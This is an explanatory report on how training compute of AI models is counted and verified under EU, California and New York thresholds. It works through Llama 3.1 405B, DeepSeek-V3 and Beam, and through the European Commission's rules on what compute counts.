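# Measuring and verifying reported AI training compute

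## What training compute is and who has to report it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to produce an AI model. Laws in the European Union, California and New York use this number to identify the most powerful models, and they place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set threshold. Developers count the operations themselves, and they know which chips they used, for how long and for what work. A regulator checking the count starts with much less information.

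### From tokens to operations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. The model itself is a much larger set of numbers, called parameters or weights. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

To predict the next token of a text, the chips multiply the numbers that represent the text so far by the model's parameters and add up the results, layer after layer. This is called a forward pass. During training, the software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Finally, the software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction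 that reduces the error and repeats the process on more text.

Inference means running a model without changing its parameters, and it needs only forward passes. These involve nearly the same arithmetic as forward passes in training, which makes it harder for an outside observer to tell inference from training.

Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the longest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training covers all later changes to the parameters, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model produces those attempts by inference, so reinforcement learning involves both inference and parameter updates.

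Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP here is always a count, while a chip's speed is in FLOP per second. Many developers instead publish GPU-hours, the number of chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) multiplied by the hours they ran. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP also requires the speed the chips sustained, which is well below the maker's advertised peak. For example, a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million GPU-hours, or about a month on 10,000 chips. The same chips would need more than nine months for 10^26 FLOP.

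### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute gives regulators something to measure early enough to act before a model's release, because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance, whereas test scores require a trained model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives this as one of several reasons for using compute. It adds that a high threshold covers companies with a great deal of money and exempts small ones, and that third parties such as cloud providers could in principle check how much hardware a customer used without looking inside the model.

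The main reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart from the research group Epoch AI of 231 language models, in which models with larger training runs tend to predict text better. The relationship is strongest for pre-training. Post-training can add a particular skill with comparatively little compute, and compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks better than its performance on any one task.

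Training compute has also become a weaker indicator of a model's ability. Some models now gain much of their ability by reasoning for longer during use, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or roughly tenfold every year and a half, so any fixed threshold quickly falls behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues still think compute is the best measure available before deployment, but they would use it only to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of ability over time.

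### The thresholds in December 2026

| Threshold | Where it applies | What crossing it means | Who must receive a compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines | The model is probably "general-purpose" | The regulator, on request |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk | The Commission, within two weeks |
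| More than 10^26 operations | California, since January 2026 | The developer is a "frontier developer" | Nobody |
| More than 10^26 operations | New York, from 1 January 2027 | The developer is a "frontier developer" | Nobody, unless the state adds a rule |

The lower European figure is a rule of thumb that the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses to identify general-purpose models, which must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), a law firm's summary, relates the threshold to the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on a large amount of data. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. A speech transcription model above the threshold does not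 count as general-purpose, but a broadly capable model below it can.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The count is cumulative and includes some compute used outside the training run itself, such as for generating synthetic data. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties on other grounds, including its measured capabilities and its number of users.

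Neither European threshold appears to have changed in 2026, though there has been pressure to change the higher one. Article 51(3) of the Act provides for updates as the technology develops. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the higher threshold to 10^26 because it covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They acknowledge an argument for lowering it instead, since more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. In April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

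Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm bulletin, still gave 10^23 as the current figure in the guidelines at the end of July. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but BCLP described the same criterion in July 2025, so the later date looks more like a mistake than a sign that the guidelines were revised.

### What a developer must tell, and to whom

A European provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will meet it. The second trigger matters more for compute because, according to *Recital 112* of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources, so a provider can know early. Erben and colleagues estimate that it would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

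Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The article doesn't list required measurements, but Erben and colleagues suggest reporting the length of training, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve) and the basic architecture, so that a regulator could recalculate the training compute. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model itself. It must also publish a list of such models and keep it up to date.

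This duty does little about the cases that most need checking. A provider whose own count comes to 9 × 10^24 has no compute-based reason to notify the regulator, but a verifier would want to know whether that count is right. For such a model, the regulator depends on the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, which covers training compute. Mayer Brown notes that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

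The Commission has been able to enforce the documentation requirements since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, but providers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

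The Commission lacks an agreed way to measure training compute. Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works across different architectures and ways of training. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

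California's law applies to developers above a compute threshold but does not require them to report the figure. The threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the law already covers a developer that has started a training run and intends to exceed the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither set of requirements includes compute, so the developer calculates it privately and the public can see at most whether a report is published.

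New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. Its revised text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a disclosure statement for large developers, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not compute. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a state office opened the registration portal in November 2026. The office may consider further reporting requirements, so it could presumably ask for a compute figure later. A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

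By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Among other things, it must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

### Under-reported runs and undeclared runs

Declarations can mislead a regulator by giving a figure that is too low or by leaving out a whole training run. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate verification problems, and the evidence for each is quite different.

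When a developer under-reports a training run, the verifier at least has a known model, a known developer and a reported figure to test. The verifier can ask for two estimates, one based on the hardware and its running time and the other on the model's size and training data, and check whether they agree. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider's workload records could provide a third estimate. The first two depend on what the developer discloses, and a developer could invent inputs that make them match, but it would find another company's records harder to falsify.

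If a developer doesn't declare a training run, there is no reported figure to test, so the verifier first has to find the run. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks do under money-laundering rules, and that regulators keep a database of large clusters and their owners. A model that performs too well for its reported compute could also prompt an investigation. This is weak evidence by itself, because better algorithms could also explain the performance.

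Employees might also come forward, and California protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection may well not cover an engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster.

A regulator might not be able to do much of this today. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators obtain cloud providers' data, and they expect comprehensive verification to need new legal frameworks or international agreements. Even a perfect audit of one declared run would not show what the developer's other chips were doing.

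### Three questions behind every figure

Checking a training compute figure means answering three questions:

1. How many operations ran?
2. Of what kind were they, training or inference?
3. Which model do they belong to?

Suppose a company's chips perform 2 × 10^26 operations in half a year. The company uses 9 × 10^25 of them to answer customers, 3 × 10^25 to generate text for training, and 8 × 10^25 to update parameters (5 × 10^25 for model A and 3 × 10^25 for model B).

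If A and B are separate models, neither reaches the US threshold of 10^26 operations, even if the compute used to generate all the text is included. If B is A with further training, its total is 8 × 10^25, or 1.1 × 10^26 if generating the text also counts, which is over the threshold. A verifier who had measured every operation on every chip could not tell from that alone which case applied.

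## Checking two published training runs: Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both models are now old, but they are useful here because their developers, unusually, published nearly everything an outsider needs to calculate training compute in two different ways. In November 2026, the company Reflection described a third model, Beam, in enough detail to do the same calculations for newer chips.

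### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

The architecture method starts from the model's size. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs two such calculations per parameter, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how the parameter itself should change, which makes 4 more. The estimate is therefore

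C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters that each token uses, and D is the number of training tokens.

The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the chip maker's data sheet. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% of that peak for language model training. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from memory or for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Developers usually report "model FLOP utilisation", which counts only the operations that the model's design requires and excludes any calculations the chips repeat to save memory.

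The hardware method includes all the computation the chips did, while the architecture method estimates how much a model of that size should have needed. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as regulators' main method because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. However, it cannot separate two jobs that shared a chip. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the provider choose either method, with a 30% margin of error.

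### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a dense model, meaning that every token uses all 405 billion parameters. Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

The simple formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier tokens in the same text, because these comparisons involve no parameters. In each layer, comparing one token with a whole text takes about 4 × width × text length operations in the forward pass, and three times that with the backward pass included. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 2 × 10^11 operations per token to the 2.43 × 10^12 from the parameters, or 8%. Only about half of these added operations are necessary, since each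 token needs to be compared only with those before it.

Longer texts have a larger effect. Erben and colleagues note that about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, where attention takes 16 times as much compute per token. Adding both parts gives about 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP, close to their detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The simple formula was about 7% too low.

Other detailed counts fall in the same range. NVIDIA's benchmark for this model uses 2.17 × 10^16 operations per 8,192-token text, which comes to 4.1 × 10^25 over the whole run. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.448 × 10^12 operations per token for the same model with 4,096-token texts, or 3.8 × 10^25 in total. The differences come largely from the assumed text length and from whether the count includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need.

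For the hardware method, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for the 405B model. That would be about 78 days on 16,384 chips. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format Meta used. Meta reports that its chips sustained 3.8 to 4.3 × 10^14, depending on the stage of training, or 38% to 43% of peak. At 4 × 10^14, the calculation is

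30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 17% above the simple formula and 9% above the detailed count. The remaining gap probably reflects time when the chips ran below the reported speed or stood idle after a failure. The card also doesn't split each model's hours by training stage, so the total may include some post-training. Either way, the run was well above the European threshold of 10^25.

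A hardware estimate based on the same card can easily go wrong. The headline figure of 39.3 million GPU-hours covers three models, so applying all of it to the largest would give 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model took 7.0 million GPU-hours, which would come to almost exactly 10^25 FLOP at the speed Meta reports for the 405B model. But Meta trained its models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model. The two estimates agree if the smaller model's chips ran at about 25% of peak. A regulator who assumed the larger model's utilisation would have placed the smaller model at the 10^25 threshold.

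### DeepSeek-V3 and the parameters that count

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks only a few of them to process each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which each token uses 37 billion, and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

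With the active parameters, the architecture method gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the European threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

The active parameter count is the right one to use, because an expert that the router skips performs no operations. Erben and colleagues recommend it. The Commission's guidelines define the simple formula in terms of "the total number of model parameters", but they offer it only for some dense models. For other models, they call for multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again depends on the active parameters. Zhao and colleagues counted operations this way for DeepSeek-V3 and got 2.5 × 10^11 per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 for the run. Their total is 13% above the simple estimate, partly because their count assumes a text length and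 so includes attention.

A verifier who doubted DeepSeek's count of active parameters could check the GPU-hours instead. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Even at 100% utilisation, those chips could have performed only 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers, or 1.9 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The estimate based on total parameters, 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, is more than three times the higher limit, so it must be wrong if the reported GPU-hours are correct.

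DeepSeek's total for all stages is only slightly higher, at 2.788 million GPU-hours. It excludes earlier research and trial runs.

### Why the number format matters

An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit number but takes half the memory, and an H100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, with a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the format does not affect how many operations a run of a given size needs. It does change the peak speed used in the hardware formula, and therefore the utilisation a verifier has to assume.

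For DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.664 million GPU-hours corresponds to 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Utilisation is normally measured against the 16-bit peak. If a verifier multiplied a typical utilisation of 40% by the 8-bit peak, they would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^24.

A regulator who knew only the GPU-hours and that DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers could not have ruled out a run above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Applying a utilization of 20% to 60% to the 8-bit peak gives a range of 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

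DeepSeek used mixed precision, with 8-bit numbers for some calculations and more exact formats for others, so neither peak fits perfectly. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the compute, because a regulator would rather overestimate than underestimate it. A declared utilisation figure is of little use unless the developer also states which peak it refers to.

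### A 2026 run: Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to apply both methods to a current mixture-of-experts model. The model uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Counting all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

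A reader can also check the number of active parameters from the published dimensions. Each expert consists of three grids of 5,120 by 2,560 numbers, or about 39 million parameters. Each of the 49 layers has 256 experts, for a total of 493 billion expert parameters. The router picks 8 experts per layer, so a token uses 15.4 billion expert parameters. Adding the roughly 8 billion parameters outside the experts gives 23.5 billion, which matches Reflection's figure apart from rounding.

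Pre-training used 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reflection puts each chip's 16-bit peak at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The report's most prominent utilisation figure, 21%, applies only when training is running smoothly. Using it for the whole period would give 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.6 times the architecture estimate. Including the slow periods after restarts lowers average utilisation to 18%, and only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept. With both corrections, the hardware estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8% above the architecture estimate.

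The job had to recover from interruptions 103 times, typically losing about an hour each time. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Some of the lost time was real training, because after a crash the software went back to the last saved copy of the model and repeated the steps since then. The chips had performed the discarded steps, but those steps did not affect the final parameters. The architecture method leaves them out, while a hardware estimate includes them unless someone subtracts them.

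Median utilisation also fell in later stages, to 13.7% and then 7.7%, when Reflection trained Beam on longer texts. Using one utilisation figure for a whole development process could therefore make a compute estimate badly wrong. Neither estimate here covers Beam's reinforcement learning, which took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips of the same type.

| Run (pre-training) | Architecture method, active parameters | GPU-hours | Hardware method | Share of 16-bit peak at which the two agree |
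|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million (may include later stages) | 4.4 × 10^25 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | 3.8 × 10^24, assuming 40% | 35% |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | 13% |

The close agreement for Beam is weaker evidence than it looks. Reflection calculated its utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × the active parameters, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula cancels the peak speed and gives 6 × N × D again. NVIDIA's formula for utilisation works the same way. The comparison can still reveal a wrong running time or token count, but it would miss an error in the number of active parameters, which would affect both estimates equally.

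A verifier could avoid this circularity by taking utilisation from other companies' runs, but that would overestimate Beam's compute. Assuming 40% of peak for the full 21.9 days, the estimate would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times too high and wrongly puts Beam above the European threshold. Beam's effective utilisation was 13%, below the whole range that Erben and colleagues give as typical.

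### The concordance check

Erben and colleagues call the comparison of a developer's two estimates a concordance check. They consider a gap of more than tenfold implausible and would treat it as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs behind each estimate. It could also make a third estimate, using the energy consumed in training to calculate how long the chips must have run. They consider the check highly feasible under the Commission's existing powers.

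The tenfold limit is generous because even estimates made in good faith differ. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps of up to twofold, and they reproduce Epoch AI's comparison of 23 models, where the gap averaged 1.4-fold. The gaps for all three runs above are smaller than that average when the utilisation figure suits the run.

A tenfold limit on the gap between the two estimates would catch someone who counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in one estimate and used its GPU-hours for the other, since those results are about 16-fold apart. It would miss errors that matter more for a threshold. Suppose a developer with a run like Llama 3.1 405B gave an honest hardware estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 but understated its training tokens, giving an architecture estimate of 9 × 10^24. The gap would be less than fivefold, so the limit would not catch the error.

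The proposed way of combining the estimates makes this worse. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. If the architecture estimate in this example were 5 × 10^24, the gap would be about ninefold, still within the limit, and the harmonic mean would be 9 × 10^24. That would put a run nearly four times the threshold below it, even though one of the two estimates was honest. A regulator would presumably ask questions long before the gap reached ninefold, and nothing in the proposal prevents that. But a much lower trigger of twofold would fit the evidence on honest estimates better. A gap that size would be a reason to ask for the inputs, though it wouldn't prove wrongdoing.

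An energy estimate can help check the declared GPU-hours only if it comes from a measurement. Meta's model card lists 700 watts per chip, which is the chip's maximum power. Multiplying that by the GPU-hours gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the 405B model, but dividing by 700 watts would only return the GPU-hours that Meta declared. Meta seems to have calculated the card's carbon emissions from the GPU-hours too, since they work out at about 0.41 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for all three Llama models. A meter reading from the data centre or the electricity supplier would add new information, and power measurements on the chips might too.

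Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect deliberate fraud. A developer with a run like Meta's could declare 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and 6.75 million GPU-hours instead of 30.84 million. Both methods would then give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold and a closer match than honest figures would usually produce.

Anyone who downloads Llama, DeepSeek-V3 or Beam can count the parameters and see how many experts the router selects, but the files don't record how many tokens the developer used or how long the chips ran. For a closed model, the regulator would also have to take the parameter count on trust unless it inspected the model.

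## What the European Union's rule counts as training compute

A developer runs many computing jobs to produce a model, and a formula such as 6 × N × D does not show which of them to count. For models on the European market, an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which to include. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

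### A narrow definition and a wide one

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. The narrow definition covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. It applies to models without systemic risk, so providers use it to check whether a model has passed 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which a model is probably general-purpose.

The wide definition, cumulative training compute, applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It comes from Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

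If a company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate text and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on it, the narrow total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the wide total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list everything that belongs in the wide total, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. It gives examples of what to include and what a provider may leave out, and warns that the exclusions may change.

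| Compute used for | Counts toward 10^25? | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes directly to the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider had to generate all the samples to find the ones it kept |
| Training weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None |
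| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They are diagnostic and do not improve the model |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None |
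| Recomputing activations | No | It only saves memory |

### Where the list is hard to apply

The rule on synthetic data counts the compute used to generate samples even if the model is never trained on them. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But the provider may leave out "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded". The boundary between rejected samples and failed experiments is unclear. Suppose a company generates ten batches of text, trains a small model on each to see which works best, and keeps one batch. All ten batches count if this is selection, but only one counts if the other nine were failed experiments. The computation is the same in both cases, so a verifier would have to rely on the company's account of what it intended.

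The exemption for public data depends on whether the data is publicly accessible, not on who generated it or when they published it. On a literal reading, a provider could lower its compute total by publishing its own synthetic data. The annex does not say whether the Commission would accept this if the provider published the data for that purpose.

Suppose a company owns a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the company starts a new model from that model's weights, the new model's total includes all 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total excludes that compute if the company uses distillation, which means training the new model to imitate the outputs of the older one, called the parent. Compute used to generate private text with the parent still counts. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the parent's training, which clearly can contribute to the new model's capabilities.

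The exemption also applies when the parent and the new model are the same. Read literally, this would exempt a model's own training whenever the model served as its own teacher. But providers must always count compute that directly updates the parameters, so the Commission probably means only that they need not count that training twice.

The provider may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, which scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The annex doesn't mention the compute used to run the reward model, but that compute seems to count under the general rule because the scores shape the final model.

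The backward pass uses activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and recalculate them. The forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter and token, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the chips' work. A hardware estimate based on model FLOP utilisation already excludes this extra work, but a provider that measures everything the chips did may have to subtract it.

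### How the synthetic data rule changed

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), published by its AI Office in April 2025, proposed a somewhat different list. The draft had no exemption for public synthetic data. It allowed a provider using another company's data to make a reasonable estimate, since the provider might not know how much compute went into the data or how many samples that company had rejected. It excluded compute for research, prototypes and test runs before the main pre-training run. The final version relies less on timing and more on whether an experiment improved the model only through what people learned from it.

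Microsoft wanted to drop the synthetic data requirement entirely. Its position paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that all of a synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data, so the compute used to generate it has no direct connection to what the model learns from. It also argues that isolating the compute for the parts that are used is technically infeasible. The paper has no named author, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists it as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary to the economics ministry in June 2025.

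Counting discarded samples partly answers the second objection, because a provider needs only the total compute used to generate the dataset and doesn't have to trace which samples it used. Microsoft's objection is stronger when several models share a dataset, since the annex doesn't specify whether each model's total must include all of that compute.

### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method to estimate compute if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. If the total exceeds the threshold, they report it to two significant figures.

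The European Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training is complete. Providers should estimate the cumulative total before the main pre-training run starts, so they must forecast later stages too. The April draft asked only for a forecast of pre-training compute at that point, because providers might not yet know how much the later stages would need. The draft also presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.

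If a provider declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 30% of that is 2.4 × 10^24, so the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is above the threshold, as it is for any declared figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. Conversely, a provider that declares as much as 1.4 × 10^25 may be below the threshold.

The Act itself requires a provider to notify once it knows that its model will pass 10^25, so the 30% margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. This holds even though the margin's wording, read literally, would let a provider that believes its total is 1.04 × 10^25 report 8 × 10^24, since the two are within 30% of each other. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life.

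This makes a borderline figure hard to challenge. If an auditor recalculated the 8 × 10^24 run and got 1.04 × 10^25, the model would be above the threshold, but the provider's original estimate could still have been acceptable. To show a breach of the duty to notify, the regulator would need evidence of what the provider knew and when.

The margin is also tight compared with the differences between estimation methods. Erben and colleagues report an average gap of 1.4-fold. With a gap of that size, a provider that reported the lower estimate would be outside the 30% margin if the higher one were correct, while one that reported the higher estimate would be just inside it if the lower one were correct.

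### Why every operation counts the same

The Commission doesn't explain why precision doesn't affect the count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends the same rule in its May 2024 *Issue Brief*, arguing that the number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues add that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

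Very low precision makes the rule harder to apply. BitNet models store most of their parameters in about one bit each, which lets chips replace most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the simple formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for large BitNet models. A run of 10^26 FLOP under the usual formula would then count as only 2.7 × 10^24. However, they derive the 0.16 from the energy the operations use, not from their number. This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to count every operation equally, which would count an addition the same however little energy it uses.

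The European annex does not mention integer arithmetic, which California's law explicitly includes. The Frontier Model Forum would count it too.

### Three rival ways of counting

Erben and colleagues would count less compute than the Commission does. They would include a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

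Their example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11. They would count the search because the positions it produced were suited to the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

Ordinary synthetic data fails this test, since a developer can store it, sell it or use it for several models. Erben and colleagues compare it to human-written text, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. They also want companies that generate their own data to be treated the same as companies that buy it, and they doubt that an auditor could always recognise synthetic text or identify the model that wrote it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 poses a serious problem for their proposal because it explicitly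 lists synthetic data generation. The Commission would have had trouble adopting their rule without departing from the recital.

They would also exempt minor techniques from detailed tracking if together these account for less than 20% of the total. They argue that estimates are already uncertain by about that much, and that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. The regulator could still ask for the details. Near a threshold, the exemption could affect whether a model is counted as exceeding it. For example, a provider that tracked 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and left out just under 20% of its total could have used slightly more than 10^25.

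Erben and colleagues count compute for combined models in two ways. When a developer merges models into one set of weights, they count any shared base model once and add the compute unique to each model. When a developer uses existing models as the starting point for a new one, such as a mixture-of-experts model, they count only the compute of the largest. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore contribute 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that this happens.

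The study gives two inconsistent methods for reaching a final figure. Its annex recommends the harmonic mean of the two estimates, while its main text recommends the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The geometric mean would make it harder for a developer to get below the threshold with one false estimate. For a run like Llama 3.1 405B with a false architecture estimate of 5 × 10^24, the geometric mean would be 1.5 × 10^25, while the harmonic mean would fall below 10^25.

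Like the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum leaves out the compute used for recomputed activations and abandoned versions of a model. It excludes recomputed activations because they save memory without making the model more capable, and abandoned versions because the final model does not explicitly include any information from them. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum would count all the compute. It would not add together the compute of models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter. The Forum's brief doesn't cover synthetic data.

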